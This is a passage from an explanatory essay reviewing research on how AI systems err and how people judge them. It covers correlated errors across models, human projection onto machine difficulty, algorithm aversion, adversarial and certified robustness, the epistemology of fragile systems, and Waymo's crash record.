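Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers, which few people would tolerate. This helps with erratic errors, and Hägele and colleagues found that combining answers reduced error-incoherence. Repeating a question in the same words does not correct an error that the model makes every time, but rewording the question may help, since the models in Kelly and colleagues' test usually failed only one version in a family. As models improve on easy tasks, repetition may fail to reveal a larger share of their remaining mistakes. It is difficult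 to compare models directly with people, because a person who answers the same question 30 times remembers the earlier answers.

### Errors that models share

Asking a different model might expose a mistake that asking the same model again does not. Developers already use language models to grade and monitor one another on a large scale, and this practice depends on the models failing in different cases. Two 2025 studies, one by Goel and colleagues and one by Kim and colleagues, found that the errors of different models are substantially correlated, and more so as models become more capable.

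Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined what this does to a second opinion. They had 15 models from five families, meaning groups of related models, judge whether statements were true. The dangerous case is false agreement, in which two models both accept a false statement and nothing alerts the user. If the models accept false statements at rates p1 and p2, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

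false agreement = p1p2 + ρ √(p1(1 − p1)) √(p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If two models each accept 20% of false statements and their errors are independent, they would overlap on 4% of those statements. With a correlation of 0.36, they would overlap on 4% + 0.36 × 16%, or about 9.8%.

Choosing models from different families may do little to reduce false agreement. When Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity, choosing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false statements. With another type of classifier, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows why the benefit is small. In the example with two 20% error rates, reducing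 the correlation to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Using a more accurate checker can help more. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but one model is replaced with another that accepts only 10% of false statements, false agreement falls to 6.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested models whose internals can be inspected, and they had each pair judge fixed statements. They expect that errors may overlap even more when one model checks the other's work. People also share errors (κ = 0.331 between human observers), so two doctors are not fully independent either. But a user who treats agreement between two chatbots as strong confirmation may be counting much of the same evidence twice.

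## How people judge a machine after seeing it err

Users almost never see a full record of a system's errors, so they guess how it will do on the next task from a handful of right and wrong answers. People constantly make such guesses about each other. For example, we expect someone who fails at long division to fail at calculus too.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe this reasoning mathematically. In their model, people place whoever attempts a task on a single scale of ability and place the tasks on a single scale of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. When people judge a machine, they also let human difficulty stand in for the machine's own:

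perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

If λ is 0, people correctly judge how hard a task is for the AI. If λ is 1, they assume that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux call this habit human projection.

Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system solves 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weak system solves 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. A single result then changes the user's opinion as follows.

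| What the user sees | Chance that the system is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| It fails an easy task | 14% |
| It fails a hard task | 33% |
| It solves an easy task | 58% |
| It solves a hard task | 75% |

People lose the most trust in a machine when it fails an easy task, because they assume a strong system would rarely do so. This reasoning is sound for pupils in a maths exam, but it holds for a machine only if the tasks that people find easy are also easy for the machine.

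Dreyfuss and Raux tested the model with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school maths test. The 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for the average adult, but it failed about a fifth of the questions however hard people found them. The researchers asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would answer particular questions correctly, and 222 others to predict whether a random person would. When the share of people who failed a question was 10 percentage points higher, predictions were 6.5 points lower for the person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants therefore expected difficulty to affect ChatGPT less than a person, but it hardly affected ChatGPT at all. After seeing one result, participants also lowered their predictions more when the failed question was easy and raised them more when the correctly answered question was hard,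 as the model predicts.

People also tend to expect image classifiers to make the mistakes humans make. In *The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks*, Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) altered pictures of tools in 17 ways. None of the changes substantially impaired human recognition, but almost all of them impaired nearly all six classifiers tested, often catastrophically. People's expectations of the classifiers were closer to human errors than to the classifiers' actual performance.

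### Why a more capable model can disappoint

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, study how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. They call this way of predicting the human generalization function. To measure it, they asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such examples. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and covered subjects from law and moral philosophy to logic puzzles.

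For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that were likely to produce a change. BERT, a small language model, was trained on the responses to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that knew only whether the first answer was right. People's generalizations therefore follow regular patterns. Wrong answers also changed beliefs more often than right ones, with the average predicted chance of a change being 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

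These patterns can make a better model less accurate in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model may correctly conclude that it can do only arithmetic, use it only for that, and always get right answers. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems may give it all three kinds of problem. If the three are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong.

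To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues tested Alpaca, StripedHyena Nous, Mistral Instruct, three sizes of Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used BERT to estimate how confident people would be on each question and scored the match between confidence and results:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, b is the estimated belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. Dividing by the highest possible total puts the result between 0 and 1. An α of 1 represents a user who relies on the model when at least 50% sure it is right, and an α of 99 represents one who has to be at least 99% sure.

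| Model | Score when errors are cheap (50% sure) | Score when errors are costly (99% sure) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when errors had minor consequences and worst when they had serious ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, leading them to use the models where they fail.

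The second column supports a weaker claim than that. At an α of 99, right answers hardly count, so the score is close to the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong. People would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61% on its own. The difference is tiny, and the score gives GPT-4 no credit for making fewer errors. The figures do show that people's doubts would hardly have helped identify the questions that any of these models failed. GPT-4 probably scored slightly lower because it more often got the first question right, which raised people's confidence in its later answers, including the wrong ones.

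All eight models are now old, but Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that intuitions about how AI generalizes from task to task are still very inaccurate. They asked leading models from late 2025 for a web app to practise chess endgames. The models could write competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but often filled it with impossible positions. A novice programmer might struggle to make the pieces draggable but would at least check that the endgames worked. Later models may well have overcome this failure.

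### Algorithm aversion and its opposites

The best-known experiments on how people respond to a machine's errors used simple statistical models. In the first study of *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done compared with their classmates. The researchers randomly assigned them to see 15 forecasts by a statistical model, make 15 of their own, do both, or do neither. Those who saw or made forecasts also learned the true results. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

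People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, although it was the better bet in every condition. The result held in a second task, forecasting how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also held when the choice was between the model and another person, so it does not depend on people's confidence in their own forecasts. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model beat the human. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the smaller studies the difference was not statistically significant.

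Participants in the first study also estimated how often each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth.

| | Statistical model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after seeing neither perform | 47% | 37% |
| Estimate after seeing only the model | 28% | 33% |
| Estimate after seeing both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual result | 18% | 14% |

Seeing the model err made people's beliefs about it more accurate, so some of their loss of confidence was warranted. But they did not lower their opinion of themselves to match. Those who saw only the model came to believe they were better than it. Those who saw both still rated the model slightly higher on average, but Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people bet on the model only if they were clearly more confident in it than in the human. Participants in the later studies also believed that people were better at learning from mistakes,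 which fits Galois' view that we trust people because they are teachable.

Other experiments found the opposite preference. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which laypeople gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The experiments measured the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the advice. A person who first guesses 100, receives the advice 200 and settles on 140 has moved 40% of the way.

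The two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants were also more confident in the model than in the human until they saw the model perform. People may start out favouring an algorithm and lose that preference once they watch it make mistakes.

Automation bias, a form of overreliance in which people accept an automated aid's output instead of checking for themselves, also depends on what people have seen. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a simulated system with an aid that identified faults. The aid's failures changed trust and automation bias more than its correct recommendations did. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people completed 40 trials in which they tried to recognize images, received a recommendation, answered again and then reported their trust. A failure again changed trust more than a success. A long run of correct advice is therefore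 risky, because nothing has yet happened to make the user start checking.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 163 studies, with 82,078 participants, to show when people prefer AI. It reports Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. People favoured AI (d = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual. Otherwise they favoured humans (d = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting.

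Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21) among 76,142 people in two decades of experiments. The aversion has shrunk towards zero in recent years, particularly in judgments of AI's competence, and effects were smaller in more realistic studies. A laboratory result from 2015 may therefore overstate people's aversion to AI today. These analyses mostly concern whether people prefer AI or humans, not whether that preference is warranted.

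### Whether un-humanlike errors cost more trust

If people assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for machines, they should lose more trust in a machine when it fails at an easy task than when it fails at a hard one. Earlier studies support this. In experiments with an automated aid for spotting targets, people trusted the aid less if it missed easy targets than if it missed only difficult ones. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, a failure lowered trust slightly more when participants had got the answer right on their own, though the difference was only marginal. Papenmeier and colleagues found in 2022 that people judged a model less accurate when its errors were on tasks described as "easy" rather than "difficult" or "impossible".

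Dreyfuss and Raux tested a related idea outside the laboratory, with a chatbot called Dewey that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Other parents had rated all the answers as equally useless, but one group saw misunderstandings that a reasonable person might have made. For example, advice on where to install a car seat doesn't help someone who asked which one to buy, but an answer about baby food would seem much stranger to them.

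The unreasonable errors reduced trust 75% more than the reasonable ones. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and one to parenting articles, 39% of participants who had seen unreasonable errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Later, about 6 people (1.3%) and 15 people (3.3%) in these groups used it, numbers so small that the attitudes and the choice of link are better evidence. Parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so the unreasonable errors were a poor guide to its overall quality.

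*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers recorded their hypotheses in advance. In the experiment, 577 American adults judged a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched it attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. They earned 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether it would succeed. Each of six groups saw the tool make one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then saw a summary of the results.

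In the second phase, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. Success paid 50 cents. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and participants whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. The bid determined whether they bought the chance but not how much they paid, so their best strategy was to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them. Participants did not learn how the tool had done until the end, so their bids reflected only what they had seen in the first phase.

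More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Difficulty did not matter more after several errors than after one.

However, easy-task errors did more than hard-task errors to lower people's ratings of how useful they expect AI to be. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy-task errors also bid less than those who saw five hard-task errors. Anthis and colleagues found this second result in an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

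The experiment is good evidence against a large effect of difficulty on bids in this setting. The standard error is about 1 cent, so the data are consistent with anything from a 3-cent penalty for errors on easy tasks to a 1-cent advantage. A 3-cent penalty would be as large as the effect of two additional errors, so the experiment does not show that difficulty is irrelevant. Anthis and colleagues also tested whether errors on easy tasks lowered bids at least as much as two extra errors on hard tasks, allowing a margin of 5 cents. One of two comparisons passed, but two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so a comparison could pass even if difficulty had no effect.

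Bids are also an insensitive measure here. If the tool's success rate had stayed the same after the first phase, a chance to win 50 cents would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Bids were only 6 cents lower after five errors than after one, rather than 20, perhaps partly because participants doubted their own instructions. A subtler effect would therefore be hard to detect. The average bid also does not show whether people learned where the tool fails. Someone who saw it fail on simple diagrams might bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the average measures the level of reliance, whereas learning the pattern would improve discrimination.

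Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing alignment from clarity. A pattern of errors is aligned if it matches what the user expected, and clear if the user is certain about what the tool can and cannot do. Alignment makes clarity easier because the user needs fewer examples, but a pattern can also become clear through experience or because it is obvious. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation, yet people use it without hesitation because they know what to expect. In the diagram experiment, a pattern of failing on simple cases was probably about as easy to notice as a pattern of failing on complex ones, so the two may have differed in alignment but hardly in clarity.

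This might also explain why the parents reacted differently. They saw only a few misunderstandings, with no obvious pattern, and had to judge the chatbot by how strange its answers were. The diagram group saw ten results and a summary, so it had less need to guess. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and no one has yet shown that clarity is the reason. Anthis and colleagues propose testing this by tying errors to something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in the labels, or by making them random. They expect unclear patterns to reduce reliance more than clear but unexpected ones.

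### Why a good average can be hard to use

Gans (2026) uses economics in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* to show the harm done by an unclear pattern of errors. He compares the range of possible tasks to a river and the things an AI knows to pylons holding up a bridge. Between pylons, the AI must infer the answer from what it knows on either side. Its answers become less reliable as the gap widens, as planks sag more over a longer span.

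Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the span under someone crossing averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the pylons stand at random, the span under a random task is on average twice as long as the average span.

In Gans's model, the expected squared error on a span of length X averages X/6. The payoff from using the AI on a task is 1 − error/q, where q is the most error the user can tolerate. The payoff from not using it is 0. With q = 1, the model gives these results.

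| How the user decides | Average payoff per task |
|---|---|
| What a user would expect from the average span | 1 − 5/6 = 0.17 |
| Uses the AI for everything | 1 − 6.8/6 = −0.13 |
| Uses it only on the short spans | 0.2 × (1 − 2/6) = 0.13 |
| Uses it for everything after the number of pylons doubles | 1 − 3.4/6 = 0.43 |

The same AI harms someone who uses it everywhere but helps someone who knows where it is reliable. Doubling the number of pylons halves the error and makes the AI worth using even for someone who doesn't know where it is reliable, but the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones and take up 80% of the crossing. Gans argues that this is why surprising failures persist as average scores improve.

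The gap between 5 and 6.8 metres depends on how a benchmark is built. A test that sampled tasks in the proportions users bring them would give the right average. The paradox matters when the test gives each region of tasks equal weight regardless of size, or takes too many questions from areas where the AI performs well. The model is theoretical and includes no measurements of real systems. But its main point holds even when the benchmark is right, because users cannot tell from an accurate average whether to rely on the AI for the task at hand.

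Another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux suggests that many people fail to use a machine selectively even when its strengths follow a simple pattern. They divided maths questions into blue and green ones. People answered 78% of the blue questions and 23% of the green ones correctly, while the AI answered 66% of each correctly. Participants assigned 60 questions, half of each colour, to a person or the AI and saw the result each time. They then made a final choice for each colour, and the best choice was a person for blue and the AI for green.

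When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants made the best choice and 34% gave the AI every question. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% made the best choice and 15% gave it every question. Dreyfuss and Raux explain this through projection, in which people who see the AI do much better on the hard questions conclude that it has more ability and so expect it to do better on the easy ones too. The groups had only 59 and 58 people, and the mistake made little difference to the score, since giving the AI every question would yield about 13 right answers out of 20 instead of 14.

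Participants also had the colours to help them, but real tasks seldom come with such labels. The models in Kelly and colleagues' test often failed just one of four versions of the same puzzle, so a user who knew the success rate for that kind of puzzle would still not know which version to check.

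## Robustness to changed inputs, and whether it earns trust

A model that solves three versions of a puzzle and fails the fourth lacks robustness, because the details that differ between the versions should not matter. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) describes robustness in terms of a system, its task and its environment. For a driverless car, the task is to reach a destination, and the environment includes roads, traffic and weather. The car is robust if a new destination or roadworks leave its safety roughly unchanged. It can change how it drives to stay safe, for example by slowing down in snow. Robustness is also a matter of degree. Snow makes driving harder for everyone, so it is useful to compare the drop in the car's performance with the drop another driver would have on the same road.

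Inputs can change in several ways. An attacker can create an adversarial example by making tiny changes chosen to cause a mistake. In distribution shift, conditions change without anyone intending harm, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or admits a different mix of patients. Users can also word the same request differently. Robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to the others. Jensen and colleagues set deliberate attacks aside as a matter of security, and caution that even incidental changes can push modern systems off a "cliff", where performance collapses with little warning.

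### Adversarial examples

To make an adversarial example, an attacker with access to an image classifier calculates how the classifier's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. A person usually sees no difference. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, mentions a picture that looks exactly like a horse but a model classifies as a dog, and a method that changes a model's answer by altering a single pixel.

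Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model gets right under the worst change within a set size:

robust accuracy = share of pictures x for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, y is the correct label, δ is the change to the picture and ε is the largest size allowed for that change. If a model labels 95 of 100 pictures correctly and an attacker can make it mislabel 30 of those 95, its robust accuracy is at most 65%. It could be lower, because a better attacker might make it mislabel more.

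The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step, the developer searches for the most damaging changes to a batch of training pictures, then adjusts the model to label the altered pictures correctly. The adjusted model has new weaknesses, so the developer repeats the cycle many times. This takes much more computation than ordinary training and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on unaltered pictures.

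Progress has been slow even on easy pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached a robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures from the team experiment described earlier. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Without an attacker, the best models got nearly all of these pictures right.

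### Guarantees from noise

An attack that fails doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a better attack may succeed. Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed the best-known method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the top answer wins a share pA of the copies and the runner-up a share pB, no change smaller than the following radius can alter the result:

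radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The guarantee works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Even the worst such change can therefore take only a limited share of the vote from the winner. The limits in this example are as follows.

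| Size of the change | Lowest possible share for the top answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.50 | 61% |
| 0.64 | 50% |

More noise can widen the radius, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' system correctly classified 49% of the test pictures with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification.

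These radii are small. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white changes its three colour values by 1 each, which gives a size of √3, or about 1.73. This is well outside the radius of 0.64, so the guarantee doesn't cover every change to even a single pixel.

The measure also doesn't account for what the picture shows. Vandenburgh points out that an X-ray of a patient standing a few centimetres to one side shows almost the same situation, but may be far from the original when compared pixel by pixel. A certificate therefore doesn't protect against most natural shifts. It also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, since a system that calls every picture a cat is perfectly stable. Because the system estimates pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds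 only with a stated, very high probability.

### People under the same changes

These attacks can also affect human vision. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool several image classifiers at once and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The changes made people more likely to choose the wrong category. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues found an effect even when people could look for as long as they liked, which suggests that it doesn't depend on brief exposure. Participants saw two versions of a picture and had to say, for example, which looked more like a cat, whether or not either showed one. They chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value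 had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

People and classifiers are therefore sensitive to some of the same faint patterns, but people are much less sensitive. The changes slightly biased people's answers in a forced choice, whereas similar changes can make an undefended classifier confidently name the wrong object. Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people some of the pictures that had fooled their best model. They estimated that human accuracy under such attacks would level off at around 90%, partly because some attacks alter a tiny picture so much that it no longer shows the original object. By this estimate, people outperform the best defended model by about 16 percentage points, and perfect robust accuracy on this test is not a sensible goal.

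Wording affects people more strongly. In a 1941 experiment, the pollster Donald Rugg found that 62% of Americans said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. Schneier and Sanders had this kind of effect in mind when they called prompt sensitivity one of the more human oddities of language models.

Language models' sensitivity to wording resembles people's less than it seems to. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja and colleagues (2023) gave nine models pairs of survey questions that differ in ways known to shift people's answers. The models' answers generally did not shift as people's do, but they did shift after changes, such as typing errors, that made no significant difference to people. Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that changes to prompt formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, could move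 Llama-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Rugg's respondents may have heard a real difference in tone between "forbid" and "not allowed", but an extra space doesn't change a question's tone.

Those models are old, but later ones had related weaknesses. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev and colleagues, 2025) reported that a reasoning model became more than twice as likely to get a maths problem wrong when the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives was added to it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes models that failed to notice changes to familiar pictures. When asked to count the stripes on an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe added, they tended to answer three, and they counted correctly in only about 17% of such altered pictures. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger, though they still get some simple visual questions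 in *Humanity's First Exam* wrong. People's remaining advantage seems to be greatest when a picture or scene looks familiar but has changed in a way that matters. The evidence is patchy, though, because researchers often test models on altered inputs without testing people on the same ones.

### Whether a fragile system can give knowledge

Vandenburgh argues that even if a system is right nearly all the time, it matters that it would have failed on inputs nobody gave it, because trusting a system means treating its output as sufficient for belief, and we should believe only what we are in a position to know.

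Vandenburgh's main example is a model that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. A hospital trains it on images of healthy patients from one collection and images of infected patients from another. The collections differ in other ways, such as the amount of space above the patients' shoulders, and the model learns to use these differences. It may still be accurate, but some of its correct diagnoses depend on how the patient happened to stand. Vandenburgh compares this to reading a stopped clock at the moment it is right.

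The comparison rests on what philosophers call safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is also true in similar situations where the person would hold it. Researchers can test the model for safety by pairing healthy lungs with the background of an infected patient's X-ray. When DeGrave and colleagues did this with real Covid detectors, they performed worse. Such a detector can be right about a patient without giving the doctor knowledge, because it might have given the same answer if the patient had been healthy.

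A model can be safe even if it uses irrelevant features. Vandenburgh imagines one that must report whether x is 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers 1 if z is above 0.5. The irrelevant number y, also 0 or 1, affects the calculation but never the answer, so the output is safe. A model can also be safe without resisting every possible attack. Visitors to an ordinary zoo know they are looking at zebras, even though someone could fool them by painting mules to look like zebras. Safety depends on whether attacks are likely where the system is used, so a hospital may do better to keep attackers out of its records than to train a model that resists them.

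Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek apply this view to computers. On their account, robustness matters because it is evidence that a system will stay accurate outside the laboratory. The odd basis for the Covid model's predictions does no harm as long as the model stays accurate in the hospital that uses it. If it fails there, the hospital can object to the errors themselves without relying on a theory of knowledge.

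Vandenburgh replies that high accuracy can be easy to achieve. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that almost never reports it will be right about 98% of the time. A court also wouldn't hold a bus company liable for a crash just because it runs 80% of the city's buses. The disease example is weaker than it seems, because a reliabilist can say that overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a program that finds almost none of the sick. The bus example is stronger, but it may show only that punishing someone requires a particular kind of evidence.

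In practice the two views often agree. Suppose a detector mistakes SARS for Covid. Vandenburgh says that it gives knowledge where SARS is very rare but not where SARS is common, because there the patient could easily have been someone with SARS. A reliabilist who measures the detector's accuracy in each hospital reaches the same verdict. If one in a thousand of the patients it flags has SARS, a positive result is right 99.9% of the time; if one in four does, it is right 75% of the time. The views disagree only when a misleading clue keeps producing correct answers everywhere the system is used. A hospital can seldom be sure of that in advance, so both views give it a reason to test the model with altered images before relying on it.

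### What users notice

Fragility is hard for users to see because it concerns what a system would have done with a different input, and they normally see one answer to one input. Jensen and colleagues report that even human operators find it extremely difficult to predict which changes will harm a system's performance. The experiment with altered pictures of tools also suggests that fragility is hard to see, since people expected the classifiers to cope about as well as humans would.

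Contradictions between a model's answers are one visible sign that it lacks robustness. In *One vs. Many*, Lee and colleagues (2024) had 252 people read one, two or three passages that a language model had generated in answer to the same question, some of them wrong. When the passages contradicted each other, participants rated the AI's abilities lower but understood the information better. Understanding improved most among those who read two passages. Lower trust accompanied better use of the system, presumably because readers who see a contradiction realize that something needs checking.

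Contradictions within an answer can help too. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review studies of people who used chatbots and similar systems for tasks such as choosing a product or finding medical advice. They conclude that people rely less on wrong answers when those answers contain noticeable inconsistencies or cite sources. The evidence on inconsistencies comes mainly from an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which 308 participants answered factual questions with a chatbot's help. Readers may still miss a contradiction in a fluent answer.

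The review contains little evidence on how often people notice an inconsistency. Nearly all the studies recorded whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether they had doubted it first. A drop in reliance therefore shows that an inconsistency had an effect, but not whether users recognized it as a sign of error or merely found the answer confusing. People's own reports are a poor substitute. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, people who researched cars with a language model enjoyed the search more even when their decisions were less accurate.

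Consistency can also reassure people too much. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions twice each. It is always right on 80, always wrong on 10, and guesses at random on the other 10.

| Result of asking twice | Questions |
|---|---|
| Same answer, right | 82.5 |
| Same answer, wrong | 12.5 |
| Different answers | 5 |

A single answer is right 85% of the time and a repeated answer about 87% of the time (82.5/95), so agreement adds almost no evidence that the answer is right. A contradiction, however, is strong evidence that the model is guessing. A developer could also make a chatbot repeat itself exactly by removing the randomness from its choice of words. This would remove the contradictions but leave most of the errors, so any trust gained this way would be unwarranted.

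Telling people that errors are possible does not do much either. Blanchard and colleagues note that the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, they improved error detection and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task. This fits Anthis and colleagues' suggestion that people can work with a strange pattern of errors if it is clear to them. But someone must first find the pattern, which for many systems takes far more cases than any one user will see.

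### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Few systems have produced as many cases to judge by as the driverless taxis of Alphabet's Waymo. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower.

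These are Waymo's own figures, but other evidence supports the main finding. Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Crashes that set off an airbag, which need no such correction, were also 82% rarer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, independently studied about 50 million miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, the institute counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

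The size of the advantage is less certain because it depends heavily on the human drivers in the comparison. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but Waymo estimates the human rates at 6.71 and 2.49. It therefore reports a reduction of 90% in San Francisco and only 65% in Los Angeles. The institute found a smaller reduction in San Francisco (35%) than in Los Angeles (71%), according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so they do not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

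All of Waymo's comparisons cover ordinary streets and leave out freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles for a separate analysis. It began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In May 2026, several cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction, and Waymo stopped using freeways. In June, it recalled thousands of cars because some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return to freeways in late July.

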